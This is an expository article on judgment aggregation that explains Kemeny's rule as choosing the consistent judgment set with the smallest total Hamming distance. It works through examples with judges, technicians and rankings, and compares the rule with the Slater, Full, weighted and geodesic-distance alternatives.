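# Kemeny's rule for aggregating judgments: minimising Hamming distance, tied outcomes, and cautious and brave decision problems

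## Judgments on connected propositions, and how majority voting contradicts itself

Judgment aggregation is the branch of social choice theory that deals with groups answering several yes-or-no questions at once, where an answer to one question limits which answers to the others make sense. Courts, expert panels and promotion committees all do this. Every member has a view on every question, and the group needs a single set of answers to act on. Kemeny's rule, which descends from a method for combining rankings that Kemeny published in 1959, is one way to turn the members' answers into the group's. Each set of answers it returns is consistent, although it sometimes returns several equally good sets. Most groups would first try a majority vote on each question, which is simpler but can produce answers that contradict one another.

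Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe three experts who judge three propositions about the year 2050. The first, p, is that the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere will exceed 650 parts per million of CO₂ equivalent. The second, q, is that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. The third is the conditional p→q: if p, then q. In the logic used here, this conditional is false only when p is true and q is false. Suppose the experts, whom we will call judges, answer as follows.

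| | p | q | p→q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | no | yes |

Each judge is logically consistent. Judge 1 expects high concentrations and an ice-free ocean. Judge 2 also expects high concentrations but thinks some ice will survive, and so must reject the conditional. Judge 3 accepts the conditional but expects concentrations to stay lower and the ice to remain. Yet two of the three judges accept p, two accept p→q, and two reject q. A panel that published these majority views would be making three claims that cannot all be true: that concentrations will pass 650 parts per million, that the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free if they do, and that the Arctic Ocean will not be ice-free.

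### Issues, agendas and judgment sets

An issue is a proposition to which each person answers yes or no. The number of issues is m, which is 3 in the example. The agenda contains each issue and its negation, here p, ¬p, q, ¬q, p→q and ¬(p→q), where ¬ means "not". A judgment set is one person's answers, or the group's. Judge 2's judgment set is {p, ¬q, ¬(p→q)}, or (yes, no, no) for short, with the issues always in the order p, q, p→q.

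A judgment set is complete if it answers every issue, and consistent if all its answers can be true together. The three issues allow eight complete sets, of which four are consistent: (yes, yes, yes), (yes, no, no), (no, yes, yes) and (no, no, yes). Between them, the judges hold three of these four.

A group may want to rule out some judgment sets that are logically consistent. It can do so with an integrity constraint, a formula that every admissible judgment set must satisfy. When there is a constraint, "consistent" means consistent together with it. The climate panel doesn't need one, but if its members had all agreed beforehand that the Arctic Ocean can only become ice-free above 650 parts per million, they could adopt q→p as a constraint. That would remove (no, yes, yes) and leave exactly the sets that the three judges hold, so the majority's judgments would still be inconsistent.

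A profile lists the judgment sets of the n people, one per person. For each issue, the majority set contains the answer that more than half of the people give, if there is one. If n is odd and every individual set is complete, the majority set is also complete. In the example, the majority set is (yes, no, yes), which is complete but inconsistent.

### Two ways to write down the links

Theorists model the logical links between issues in two ways. One, used above, puts compound formulas on the agenda, so p→q is itself an issue and its form determines how it bears on p and q. The other makes every issue a plain yes/no variable and puts all the links in the integrity constraint. The judges then vote on x₁, x₂ and x₃, which stand for p, q and p→q, under the constraint x₃ ↔ (x₁→x₂). The double arrow means that both sides have the same truth value. The same four judgment sets satisfy this constraint,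 and the same majorities produce the same forbidden combination.

*The Complexity Landscape of Outcome Determination in Judgment Aggregation* (Endriss, de Haan and colleagues, 2020) compares six versions of these frameworks, including some in which the group's answers must meet a different constraint from the individuals' answers. The differences matter mostly for computation. One can translate efficiently between the formula version and a version whose constraint may contain auxiliary variables that nobody votes on, provided that one truth assignment satisfying the constraint is given. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, a framework whose constraint may mention only the issues themselves is strictly less general. Kemeny's rule can be defined from the list of admissible judgment sets alone, so the paper defines it once for all six versions.

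The version with a constraint does have the advantage of showing where the majority goes wrong. The formula x₃ ↔ (x₁→x₂) amounts to three conditions that must all hold:

- x₁ is true or x₃ is true;
- x₂ is false or x₃ is true;
- x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false.

A majority vote can never break either of the conditions that involve two variables. To break the condition "x₁ is true or x₃ is true", one majority would have to reject x₁ and another would have to reject x₃. Two majorities of the same group always share at least one member, who would have rejected both, which no consistent person does. A majority vote can break the condition with three variables, because three majorities need not have a member in common. In the example, judges 1 and 2 accept p, judges 1 and 3 accept p→q, and judges 2 and 3 reject q, so no judge belongs to all three majorities.

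This reasoning works for any agenda. Some inconsistent sets of propositions become consistent as soon as any one member is dropped. If every such set on the agenda has at most two members, majorities cannot contradict each other. If one has three or more, three people with consistent judgments can produce an inconsistent majority outcome. Each person rejects a different member of the set and accepts all the others, so every member has majority support. The judges' profile is an example, with {p, p→q, ¬q} as the inconsistent set: judge 1 rejects only ¬q, judge 2 only p→q, and judge 3 only p.

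In *Judgment Aggregation*, Grossi and Pigozzi call an agenda "non-simple" if it contains an inconsistent set of this larger kind. An agenda is simple, for example, if its issues have no logical connection, or if they run in order of logical strength, such as p, "p and q", and "p and q and r". But an agenda with just two propositions and some compound of the two is already non-simple.

The problem also arises with numerical estimates. Dietrich and List also consider three economists who estimate productivity per worker, the number of workers, and GDP, which is the product of the two. The median estimates of productivity and employment are €106,000 and 26 million workers, which multiply to €2,756 billion, but the median estimate of GDP is €2,900 billion. Averages can be inconsistent too. The average estimates of productivity and employment multiply to €3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate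 is about €3,016 billion.

### From the courtroom to a theorem

The modern literature on this problem began with work on courts by the law professors Kornhauser and Sager (1986), though Grossi and Pigozzi trace structurally similar observations back to Poisson in 1837 and the Italian legal theorist Vacca in 1921. Kornhauser and Sager's standard case is a claim for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Judge X finds both. Judge Y finds conduct that would be a breach but no valid contract, and judge Z finds a valid contract but no breach. Two of the three judges think there was a contract and two think there was a breach, so a court that votes on each issue holds the defendant liable. Only X thinks the defendant is liable, so a court that votes directly on the result finds the defendant not liable.

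In *The One and the Many*, Kornhauser and Sager (1993) called this the doctrinal paradox. They thought neither way of voting was always better, and proposed that the judges in such a case discuss which one suits it and then vote on which to use.

Whether a group should care about such a mismatch depends on what it is aggregating. Kornhauser and Sager (2004), in *The Many as One*, imagine three friends choosing between a bistro and a rib restaurant. Two think quality should decide and two think the ribs are better, but two want the bistro, one of them because it is close by. The pattern is formally the same, but nobody should mind, because the friends are expressing preferences. Each is the final authority on what they want, and the group can go to the bistro without a joint reason. A judgment, however, is a claim that can be right or wrong by a standard outside the speaker. A court or climate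 panel has to defend its reasons as well as its conclusion, and it cannot do that if they contradict each other.

List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, generalised the legal puzzle. They put all the propositions on one agenda, without distinguishing premises from conclusions, and asked whether any method could produce complete and consistent group judgments while sharing some basic features of majority voting. The method had to accept every profile of consistent individual judgment sets (universal domain) and ignore who holds which view (anonymity). The group's answer on each proposition also had to depend only on the individual answers to that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition (systematicity). They proved that no such method exists.

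Their proof uses an agenda with p, q and "p and q", but the argument carries over to the three judges. Under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many people accept it. Exactly two judges accept each of p, p→q and ¬q, so the group must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is the contradiction already described. If the group accepts none, it must, by completeness, accept their opposites, ¬p, ¬(p→q) and q, which is also a contradiction because a conditional can be false only if p is true and q is false. The argument extends to larger odd groups if we add pairs of people whose judgments on p, p→q and q are (yes, no, no) and (no, yes, yes), since each pair adds one supporter to each of p, p→q and ¬q. With an even number of people, a proposition and its negation can have equally many supporters, and the group would have to accept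 both or neither.

The theorem therefore also applies to rules other than majority voting. Requiring a two-thirds majority, or letting the minority win, would not solve the problem if the group still wants an answer on every issue.

### What has to give way

List and Pettit discuss possible ways to avoid the contradiction. A group could hope that its members' views will line up. Majority voting is consistent for an odd number of people if they can stand in a row such that, on every issue, those who say yes are all on one side of those who say no. No ordering of the three judges achieves this. A group could also make one member a dictator, or it could give up completeness and accept only propositions supported by very large majorities. With three issues, a threshold of more than two thirds guarantees consistency, but three judges can meet it only if they are unanimous. They disagree on every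 issue, so the panel would reach no judgment on any of them.

The remaining option is to treat propositions differently, by voting on some of them, the premises, and deriving the rest. If the judges take p and p→q as premises, the majority accepts both and the panel concludes that q is true, against the votes of two judges. If they take p and q as premises, the majority accepts p and rejects q, and the panel concludes that the conditional is false, again against the votes of two judges. Both procedures are consistent, but they give opposite answers on q. This may be a good solution where everyone agrees on which propositions are the premises. Legal doctrine sometimes settles that question, but an agenda alone does not.

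Premise-based voting violates what Dietrich and List call issuewise independence, the requirement that the group's answer on an issue depend only on the individual answers to that issue. This requirement is weaker than systematicity because it allows a different voting threshold for each issue. Any rule must also violate it if the rule always returns a complete and consistent set and follows the majority whenever the majority set is consistent, which seems the least one could ask.

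To see this, apply such a rule to the three judges, where it must overrule the majority on some proposition. Suppose it overrules the majority on q and answers yes. Now let judge 1 keep the set (yes, yes, yes) while judges 2 and 3 both hold (no, no, yes). Every judge's answer on q is the same as before, but the majority set is now (no, no, yes). Because this set is consistent, the rule must return it, so the group's answer on q switches from yes to no. The same kind of switch occurs if the rule overrules the majority on p or on p→q. For p, give judges 1 and 2 the set (yes, yes, yes) and judge 3 the set (no, no, yes). For p→q, give judges 1 and 3 the set (yes, yes, yes) and judge 2 the set (yes, no, no).

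Dietrich and List prove a broader version, which also covers numerical estimates. For any non-simple problem, no rule that returns a single set of answers can meet six demands together. Four are universal domain, consistent results, anonymity and issuewise independence. The fifth is that, when the group splits into two camps that each hold one complete set of answers, the rule must not favour either set as such. The sixth is that a result must not change when one more person adopts it. Kemeny's rule belongs to a family that gives up issuewise independence and, ties aside, keeps the other five.

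Independence seems to be the right demand to drop, or at least the easiest to do without. Dietrich and List ask why their economists' group estimate of GDP should depend only on individual estimates of GDP, when the estimates of productivity and employment are plainly relevant to it. They answer that independence offers some protection against strategic voting, because without it a person can sometimes change the group's answer on one issue by misreporting a view on another. This protection has some value, but on a non-simple problem a group that keeps independence, along with the four demands other than consistent results, will sometimes assert a contradiction. If the group drops independence, it can count the votes on p and p→q as evidence about q, but it then needs a principle for deciding which majority to overrule.

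## The rule defined: the consistent judgment set with the smallest total distance

Kemeny's rule chooses the consistent set of group answers that contradicts the fewest individual answers. Each person's answer on each issue counts equally, so contradicting two people on one issue is as bad as contradicting one person on two issues.

To state this precisely, start with the Hamming distance between two complete judgment sets, which is the number of issues on which they differ. Judge 1's set (yes, yes, yes) and judge 2's set (yes, no, no) agree on p but differ on q and on p→q, so the distance between them is 2. The total distance of a judgment set is the sum of its Hamming distances to all the individual sets in the profile. An outcome of Kemeny's rule is any complete and consistent judgment set with the smallest total distance. In symbols, where d is the Hamming distance and J₁, …, Jₙ are the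 individual sets,

outcomes = argmin of d(J, J₁) + d(J, J₂) + … + d(J, Jₙ), over all complete and consistent J.

"Argmin" means the set of all J that minimise the sum, and this set can have more than one member. *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure* (de Haan, 2016) defines the rule this way.

For the three judges there are only four consistent sets to compare.

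| Judgment set (p, q, p→q) | Distance to judge 1 | Distance to judge 2 | Distance to judge 3 | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (yes, yes, yes) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (yes, no, no) | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| (no, no, yes) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| (no, yes, yes) | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

The rule returns the first three sets, which are the judges' own, without breaking the tie. The majority set (yes, no, yes) would win if it were consistent, because it contradicts only one judge on each issue and so has a total distance of 3.

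### Counting agreements and overruled majorities

The rule can equally be defined by agreement. The Hamming distance between two complete sets is m minus the number of issues on which they agree, so the total distance of J is nm minus the number of individual answers that J agrees with. Since nm is the same for every J, the sets with the smallest total distance are exactly those with the most agreements.

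If N(φ) is the number of people who accept φ, the number of agreements with J is the sum of N(φ) over all φ in J. When J contains ¬p, the sum includes the number of people who reject p. *A partial taxonomy of judgment aggregation rules and their properties* (Lang, Pigozzi and colleagues, 2015) defines the rule as maximising this sum and gives the distance version as an equivalent. The three judges give nine answers in total, and each of the three outcomes agrees with five of them.

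A third version is the easiest to use by hand. Let the margin of a majority be the number of people who give the majority answer minus the number who give the other one. Overruling a majority instead of following it adds exactly the margin to a judgment set's total distance, because the set then contradicts the majority rather than the minority. The total distance of any complete set is therefore the total distance of the majority set plus the margins of the majorities it overrules. If the group splits evenly on an issue, the margin is zero and either answer adds the same distance. Kemeny's rule selects the consistent sets with the smallest sum of overruled margins. In the three-judge example, every margin is 1. Each outcome overrules one majority, for a total distance of 3 + 1 = 4, whereas (no, yes, yes) overrules two, those on p and q.

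This version also shows that if the majority set is complete and consistent, it is the rule's only outcome, because it overrules no majority and every other set overrules at least one.

### Eleven technicians and a broken machine

The three judges' margins are all equal, so their example doesn't show much of what the rule does. An example from Endriss and colleagues is a better test. A machine with four components has broken down. Initial investigations have established that component 1 is faulty, component 3 is faulty, or components 2 and 4 are both faulty. Eleven technicians then judge whether each component works. Each technician's judgment set is listed down a column.

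| Does it work? | Technicians 1–3 | Technician 4 | Technicians 5–7 | Technicians 8–11 | Yes votes | Majority | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | no | yes | yes | yes | 8 | yes | 5 |
| Component 2 | yes | yes | yes | no | 7 | yes | 3 |
| Component 3 | yes | no | no | yes | 7 | yes | 3 |
| Component 4 | yes | no | yes | no | 6 | yes | 1 |

According to the majority set, every component works, although the machine does not run. The initial finding can be written as the integrity constraint ¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₃ ∨ (¬x₂ ∧ ¬x₄), where xᵢ means that component i works and ∨ and ∧ mean "or" and "and". Of the sixteen complete judgment sets, this constraint excludes the three in which components 1 and 3 both work and at least one of the other two also works, leaving thirteen.

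The four with the smallest totals are as follows. Each entry multiplies the Hamming distance by the number of technicians in the group.

| Judgment set | Technicians 1–3 | Technician 4 | Technicians 5–7 | Technicians 8–11 | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (yes, yes, no, yes) | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 | 0 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 19 |
| (yes, no, yes, no) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2 | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 | 20 |
| (yes, yes, no, no) | 3 × 3 = 9 | 0 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 4 × 2 = 8 | 20 |
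| (no, yes, yes, yes) | 0 | 3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 4 × 3 = 12 | 21 |

The other nine sets have totals from 22 to 28, where 28 is the total for the diagnosis that everything is broken. The single outcome is therefore (yes, yes, no, yes), which means that only component 3 is faulty. Endriss and colleagues list the runners-up as (yes, no, yes, no) with 20 and (no, yes, yes, yes) with 21. They leave out technician 4's set, (yes, yes, no, no), which also has a total of 20, but this doesn't affect the outcome.

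The margins give the same answer with less arithmetic. The majority set has a total distance of 3 + 4 + 4 + 5 = 16. To satisfy the constraint, the group has to overrule the majority on component 1, which adds 5 to the distance, on component 3, which adds 3, or on components 2 and 4 together, which adds 3 + 1 = 4. Overruling it on component 3 adds the least, so the smallest total distance is 16 + 3 = 19.

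The most popular diagnosis, which technicians 8–11 share, loses to one that only three technicians hold. The popular diagnosis is at distance 3 from six of the other technicians and 2 from the seventh. The winning diagnosis is at distance 3 from technicians 8–11, but only 1 from technician 4 and 2 from technicians 1–3, so its total distance is smaller. A vote between whole diagnoses would ignore these distances, treating two technicians who differ on one component as no closer than two who differ on three.

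### The Slater rule, which ignores the size of majorities

The Slater rule is closely related to Kemeny's rule but measures distance only to the majority set. It returns the complete and consistent sets that agree with the majority set on as many issues as possible. Like Kemeny's rule, it is named after a method for combining rankings. For the technicians, it returns two sets, (yes, yes, no, yes) and (no, yes, yes, yes), because each overrules only one majority. One of these majorities is 8 to 3 and the other is 7 to 4. The Slater rule does not depend on the size of a majority, while Kemeny's rule uses this difference to choose between the two sets.

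In the technicians' profile, Kemeny's outcome is also one of Slater's, but this is not always so. If technician 4 switches to the set held by technicians 8–11, (yes, no, yes, no), the yes votes become 8, 6, 8 and 6, and the margins 5, 1, 5 and 1. The majority set is still (yes, yes, yes, yes), so the Slater rule returns the same two sets. Under Kemeny's rule, overruling the majority on component 1 or component 3 adds 5 to the total distance, but overruling the narrow majorities on both components 2 and 4 adds only 2. Kemeny's outcome is therefore (yes, no, yes, no), with a total distance of 18 against 21 for each of Slater's sets, and the two rules have no outcome in common. Lang and colleagues compare seven rules that follow the majority whenever it is consistent, and report that neither Kemeny's outcomes nor Slater's are always a subset of the other's.

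A geometric version of Kemeny's rule explains the difference. Write 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that every judgment set becomes a corner of a cube, a four-dimensional one for the technicians. The average of the eleven original judgment sets is the point g = (8/11, 7/11, 7/11, 6/11), whose coordinates are the shares of technicians who say yes. Between two corners, the Hamming distance equals the square of the ordinary straight-line distance, because the coordinates differ by 0 or 1. By a standard identity about averages,

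sum of squared distances from J to the individual sets = n × (squared distance from J to g) + (sum of squared distances from the individual sets to g).

The last term does not depend on J, so Kemeny's outcome is the consistent corner closest to the average point. For the technicians, the last term is 10 and the squared distance from (1, 1, 0, 1) to g is 9/11, which gives 11 × 9/11 + 10 = 19 again. *Note on an Extension of a Theorem of Saari and Merlin* (Zwicker, 2004) also characterises the ranking version of the rule by straight-line distance and the average position of a set of points.

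When n is odd, the Slater rule amounts to rounding g to the nearest corner, which is the majority set, and then finding the consistent corner nearest to that set. Rounding turns both 6/11 and 8/11 into 1, so the size of each majority is lost.

### Two ways to find the "nearest consistent profile"

Describing Kemeny's rule as moving the profile the minimum distance to a consistent one requires a definition of a consistent profile. The definition can't just be that every judge is consistent, because that is already true and the distance would be zero. At least two other definitions are possible, and they lead to different rules.

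One definition counts a profile as consistent when everybody holds the same consistent judgment set. Kemeny's rule then selects a consistent judgment set J that everybody could adopt with the fewest changes to individual answers. Moving person i to J takes d(J, Jᵢ) changes, so the number of changes across the group is the total distance of J. Nurmi's 2004 comparison of distance-based voting rules describes the ranking version in the same way. If the voters agree on a ranking, that ranking wins, and otherwise the rule selects the ranking they could all reach with the fewest changes.

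Kemeny's rule can return a judgment set that nobody submitted. For example, if three people judge three unconnected issues and answer (yes, yes, no), (yes, no, yes) and (no, yes, yes), the rule returns (yes, yes, yes), which has a total distance of 3. Each person's own set has a total distance of 4. Endriss and colleagues also mention an "average-voter rule", which minimises the same total but considers only sets that someone has submitted. In this example, it would return all three individual sets. It is much easier to compute than Kemeny's rule because it compares at most one set per person.

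In the other interpretation, a profile is consistent when its majority set is consistent. The group again changes as few individual answers as possible, but stops as soon as the majorities no longer contradict one another, and adopts the majority set of the altered profile. Each person's set in the altered profile must also be consistent, but people can still disagree with one another. This gives a different rule, which Lang and colleagues call the minimal profile change rule. Miller and Osherson (2009) call it Full, and it is one of four methods they compare in *Methods for distance-based judgment aggregation*.

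The three judges show that Full and Kemeny's rule can disagree. One change is enough to repair the majority set, and there are only two ways to make it:

- Judge 1 gives up p and moves from (yes, yes, yes) to (no, yes, yes). Now two judges reject p, and the majority set is (no, no, yes).
- Judge 3 accepts q and moves from (no, no, yes) to (no, yes, yes). Now two judges accept q, and the majority set is (yes, yes, yes).

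Full returns these two majority sets. Kemeny's rule returns both of them and also (yes, no, no), which is judge 2's set. A single change would make (yes, no, no) the majority set only if judge 1 or judge 3 rejected p→q and kept their other answers. Neither can do this consistently, because judge 1 accepts q and judge 3 rejects p, and either answer makes the conditional true.

Both of the permitted changes give a judge the set (no, yes, yes), which no judge originally holds and neither rule returns. If the panel adopts the constraint q→p, which excludes that set, no single change is enough. The smallest repair is then for one judge to adopt another's set, which takes two changes and can produce any of the three sets. So under the constraint Full returns all three, while Kemeny's rule returns all three with or without it. In general, as long as all the individual sets remain admissible, removing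 a set that is not an outcome leaves Kemeny's outcomes unchanged, because the other totals do not change. Full's outcomes can change, because the rule may rely on changing a judge's set to the one removed. This seems to favour Kemeny's rule, although someone who cares about how people could actually come to revise their views might think these intermediate sets matter.

Miller and Osherson's other three methods are Output, Endpoint and Prototype. Pacuit (2012), in *Voting Theory and Fair Division*, sets out all four. Output is like Full, except that the altered individual sets may be inconsistent. Endpoint picks the consistent set nearest to the majority set, and Prototype picks the consistent set with the smallest total distance to the individual sets. Each method can use any reasonable measure of distance. With the Hamming distance, Endpoint is the Slater rule and Prototype is Kemeny's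 rule.

Pacuit illustrates the differences with five people who judge a, b and "a and b". Persons 1 and 2 answer (yes, yes, yes), persons 3 and 4 answer (yes, no, no), and person 5 answers (no, yes, no), so the majority set is the inconsistent (yes, yes, no). Pacuit uses a special distance that is slightly smaller when two sets of answers differ only on "a and b". The table below uses the Hamming distance for all three profiles and names each outcome by the people who hold it.

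| Method | Three judges | Eleven technicians | Pacuit's five people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype (Kemeny) | judges 1, 2 and 3 | technicians 5–7 | persons 1–2 and persons 3–4 |
| Endpoint (Slater) | judges 1, 2 and 3 | technicians 5–7 and technicians 1–3 | persons 1–2, persons 3–4 and person 5 |
| Full | judges 1 and 3 | technicians 5–7 | persons 3–4 |
| Output | judges 1, 2 and 3 | technicians 5–7 | persons 1–2 and persons 3–4 |

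Output and Kemeny's rule minimise related quantities, which helps explain why they agree on all three profiles. With an odd number of people, reversing a majority with margin k takes (k + 1)/2 changes. The number of changes Output needs to reach a given consistent set is therefore (m + s)/2, where m is the sum of the overruled margins and s is the number of overruled majorities. Kemeny's rule minimises m and the Slater rule minimises s, so Output is in effect a compromise between the two. Full does not reduce to such a simple formula, because keeping every individual consistent can require further changes, as it did for judges 1 and 3.

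Endriss and colleagues use another name for Full with the Hamming distance, the Dodgson rule. Dodgson's voting method elects the candidate who needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring candidates in the voters' rankings to beat every rival in pairwise majority votes. The judgment rule reproduces this method if individuals must submit full rankings but the group only has to name a candidate who beats all the others. This requires different constraints on individuals and the group. Lang and colleagues impose the same constraint on both, so they say that the rule resembles Dodgson's method without matching it.

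### Rankings as a special case

In *Mathematics without Numbers*, Kemeny (1959) proposed a rule for rankings. It is the judgment rule applied to an agenda with one issue for each pair of alternatives. With three alternatives a, b and c, the issues are "a is above b", "b is above c" and "a is above c". A ranking answers all of them, and the integrity constraint is transitivity: if a is above b and b is above c, then a is above c, and likewise for every other order of the three. Of the eight complete judgment sets, transitivity rules out (yes, yes, no) and (no, no, yes), which are cyclic. The remaining six are the possible rankings.

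The Hamming distance between two rankings is then the number of pairs that they order differently. Statisticians call this Kendall's tau distance. In one of Pacuit's examples, the rankings a > b > c > d and d > a > b > c are at distance 3, because d has moved past a, b and c, whose order is unchanged. The distance is also the smallest number of swaps of neighbours needed to turn one ranking into the other. Can and Storcken (2013) therefore call it the "swap distance", and credit it to Kemeny, Kendall (1938) and Hamming (1950). Kemeny also allowed rankings with ties, and derived the distance from five conditions. Can and Storcken show that four of them are enough.

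Three voters with the rankings a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b produce the best-known failure of majority voting on rankings, the Condorcet cycle, in which majorities put a above b, b above c and c above a. In the order of issues above, the voters' judgment sets are (yes, yes, yes), (no, yes, no) and (yes, no, no). Any two voters disagree on two pairs, so each voter's ranking has a total distance of 4. The other three rankings each have a total of 5. The result is again a three-way tie, with the same totals as for the three judges.

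In voting theory, "Kemeny's rule" can mean either the method that returns the best rankings or the method that elects every candidate ranked first in at least one of them. Lang and colleagues distinguish the two. For the three voters above, the first method returns the voters' own rankings, and the second elects all three candidates.

### One rule, many names

Researchers came to the judgment version of the rule from several directions, and Endriss and colleagues and Lang and colleagues together list at least six other names for it. Miller and Osherson's term "prototype" describes the outcome as the most typical judgment set. "Distance-based rule" and "distance-based procedure" are common but imprecise, since the Slater rule and Full also minimise a distance. "Maximum-weight subagenda rule", "max-sum rule" and "simple scoring rule" refer to the version that counts agreements. The last name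 comes from the framework in Dietrich's *Scoring rules for judgment aggregation* (2011), where every proposition gets a score from each individual judgment set and the group adopts the consistent set with the highest total. Kemeny's rule uses the simplest scores, 1 for a proposition the person accepts and 0 for one the person rejects.

Lang and colleagues call Kemeny's rule the "median rule". Of the rule's names, this is the most likely to mislead, but there is a good reason for it. If several people estimate one number, the median minimises the sum of the distances to their estimates, while the average minimises the sum of the squared distances. Kemeny's rule also minimises a sum of distances, but it compares whole judgment sets and chooses only among the consistent ones.

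Dietrich and List also write about a "median rule", but theirs takes the median separately on each issue. It gave their three economists a GDP figure at odds with the figures it gave for productivity and employment. On yes/no issues, with an odd number of people, it is simply majority voting, and for the three judges it returns the inconsistent (yes, no, yes). Kemeny's rule falls under what they call distance-based rules. They prove that under the issue-by-issue median rule, nobody can move the group's answer on an issue towards their own by misreporting. This result does not extend to Kemeny's rule, under which the answer on one issue can depend on the votes on the others.

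## Counting every issue once: the unweighted Hamming distance and its rivals

The Hamming distance gives every issue equal weight. It also doesn't account for the logical links between issues, so a disagreement on p→q adds 1 even when it follows from a disagreement on q. Kemeny's rule then adds up the distances, regardless of how evenly they are spread across people. Theorists have questioned all of these assumptions, and their alternatives give different outcomes even for the three judges and the eleven technicians.

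### Asking the same question twice

Suppose someone adds ¬p ∨ q ("either concentrations will not exceed 650 parts per million, or the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free") to the climate panel's agenda as a fourth issue. This is logically equivalent to p→q, so a consistent judge must give both the same answer. Adding it changes the total distances even though the judges' opinions about the climate are the same as before.

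| Judgment set (p, q, p→q, ¬p ∨ q) | Distance to judge 1 | Distance to judge 2 | Distance to judge 3 | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (yes, yes, yes, yes) | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| (yes, no, no, no) | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| (no, no, yes, yes) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| (no, yes, yes, yes) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

Judge 2's set, the only one of the three outcomes on the original agenda to reject p→q, has dropped out, and both remaining outcomes accept p→q. The majority for p→q still has a margin of only 1, but a set that rejects p→q must now also reject ¬p ∨ q, which has the same majority. Rejecting both adds 2 to the total Hamming distance compared with accepting both.

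Copying q instead would remove judge 1's set, and copying p would remove judge 3's. By adding two redundant questions, the person who writes the agenda can choose the winner. Adding copies of p and p→q, for example, leaves judge 1's set as the only outcome, because no other consistent set accepts both.

A redundant question can also reverse a result that was not tied. The technicians' outcome, that only component 3 is faulty, won because overruling the majority on component 3 adds 3 to the total distance, while overruling the majorities on components 2 and 4 adds 4 in all. Suppose the form also asks whether component 3 can stay in the machine, and everyone agrees that it can if and only if it works. Overruling the majority on component 3 then adds 6, so the rule declares components 2 and 4 faulty and component 3 fine.

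### Weights

Copying an issue has the same effect as doubling its weight. If each issue k has a positive weight wₖ, the weighted distance between two complete judgment sets is

d_w(J, J′) = the sum of wₖ over all issues k on which J and J′ differ.

The ordinary Hamming distance sets every weight to 1. With weights, overruling the majority on an issue adds the issue's weight times its margin to the total distance. All three margins in the judges' profile are 1, so the weighted rule overrules the majority on the issue with the lowest weight, and outcomes tie only if two or more issues share that weight.

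Nehring and Pivato (2018), in *The median rule in judgement aggregation*, think equal weights make sense when the issues are symmetrical, as when a group ranks alternatives or sorts objects into classes. But when some issues are premises and others are conclusions, they write, "it would appear quite arbitrary to give them equal weight". They would give an issue a high weight if the group is very unwilling to overrule its majority on it.

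They describe premise-based voting as the extreme case, in which only the premises have influence. The weighted rule reproduces it if the weights are far enough apart. Suppose that n is odd, that the premises can be true or false in any combination, and that they settle every conclusion. Overruling the majority on a premise then increases the weighted distance on the premises by at least that premise's weight, while the distance on the conclusions is never more than n times their combined weight. If each premise weighs more than that maximum, the group always follows the majority on the premises. Much smaller differences are enough for the three judges. If p and q each weigh slightly more than p→q, the panel rejects the conditional, and if p and p→q each weigh slightly more than q, it accepts q.

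Weights make the agenda-writer's influence visible, but they don't remove it, because somebody has to choose the weights. A panel that notices that ¬p ∨ q repeats p→q can give each formula a weight of ½ and get back its original three-way tie.

Weights can also vary from person to person. In *Distance-Based Rules for Weighted Judgment Aggregation*, Slavkovik and Jamroga (2012) give each person a separate weight on each issue. Their approach is meant for computer systems as well as committees. For example, a robot without a microphone should have no weight on questions about sound, and one face-recognition program may deserve more trust than another. Aggregation then no longer treats all people or all issues equally.

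### Disagreements that follow from other disagreements

Duddy and Piggins (2011), in *A measure of distance between judgment sets*, object that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. For example, on an agenda with p, q and p∧q ("p and q"), one person might answer (yes, yes, yes) and another (yes, no, no). Both accept p, so their disagreement about p∧q follows from their disagreement about q. The Hamming distance between their answers is 2, but Duddy and Piggins think the distance should be 1.

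Their alternative depends on whether one judgment set lies between two others. A consistent set C is between A and B if it differs from both and contains every answer they share. Two consistent sets are linked if no other consistent set is between them. The geodesic distance from A to B is the number of links on the shortest path connecting them.

Duddy and Piggins derive the geodesic distance from five conditions. The first three are the usual requirements for a distance: it is zero only between identical sets, it is the same in both directions, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The fourth requires that, if some set is between A and B, there is a set C, different from both, for which the distances from A to C and from C to B add up to the distance from A to B. The fifth sets the distance between A and B at 1 if no set is between them. Only the geodesic distance meets all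 five conditions, and the Hamming distance fails only the fifth.

On the climate panel's original agenda, judges 1 and 2 are the only holders of consistent sets that accept p, so nothing lies between their sets and the distance is 1. The same is true of judges 2 and 3, whose sets are the only consistent ones that reject q. Judges 1 and 3 share only their acceptance of p→q. The set (no, yes, yes) also accepts p→q, so it lies between theirs, and the distance is 2. Adding up the geodesic distances gives:

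| Judgment set (p, q, p→q) | Distance to judge 1 | Distance to judge 2 | Distance to judge 3 | Total geodesic distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (yes, yes, yes) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| (yes, no, no) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| (no, no, yes) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| (no, yes, yes) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |

The only outcome is judge 2's set, which the redundant question eliminated under the Hamming distance. The question makes no difference here because it does not affect which sets lie between which others. Slavkovik and Ågotnes (2014), in *A Judgment Set Similarity Measure Based on Prime Implicants*, also observe that the geodesic distance counts a disagreement on equivalent issues only once.

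For this agenda, the geodesic distance is the number of disagreements about p and q. Answers on p→q have no effect, so the rule gives the same result as voting on p and q and deriving p→q. Duddy and Piggins point out that the same is true of the agenda with p, q and p∧q. The equivalence fails when the third issue is p↔q, because any two different consistent sets are then one link apart and the geodesic rule picks the most common set.

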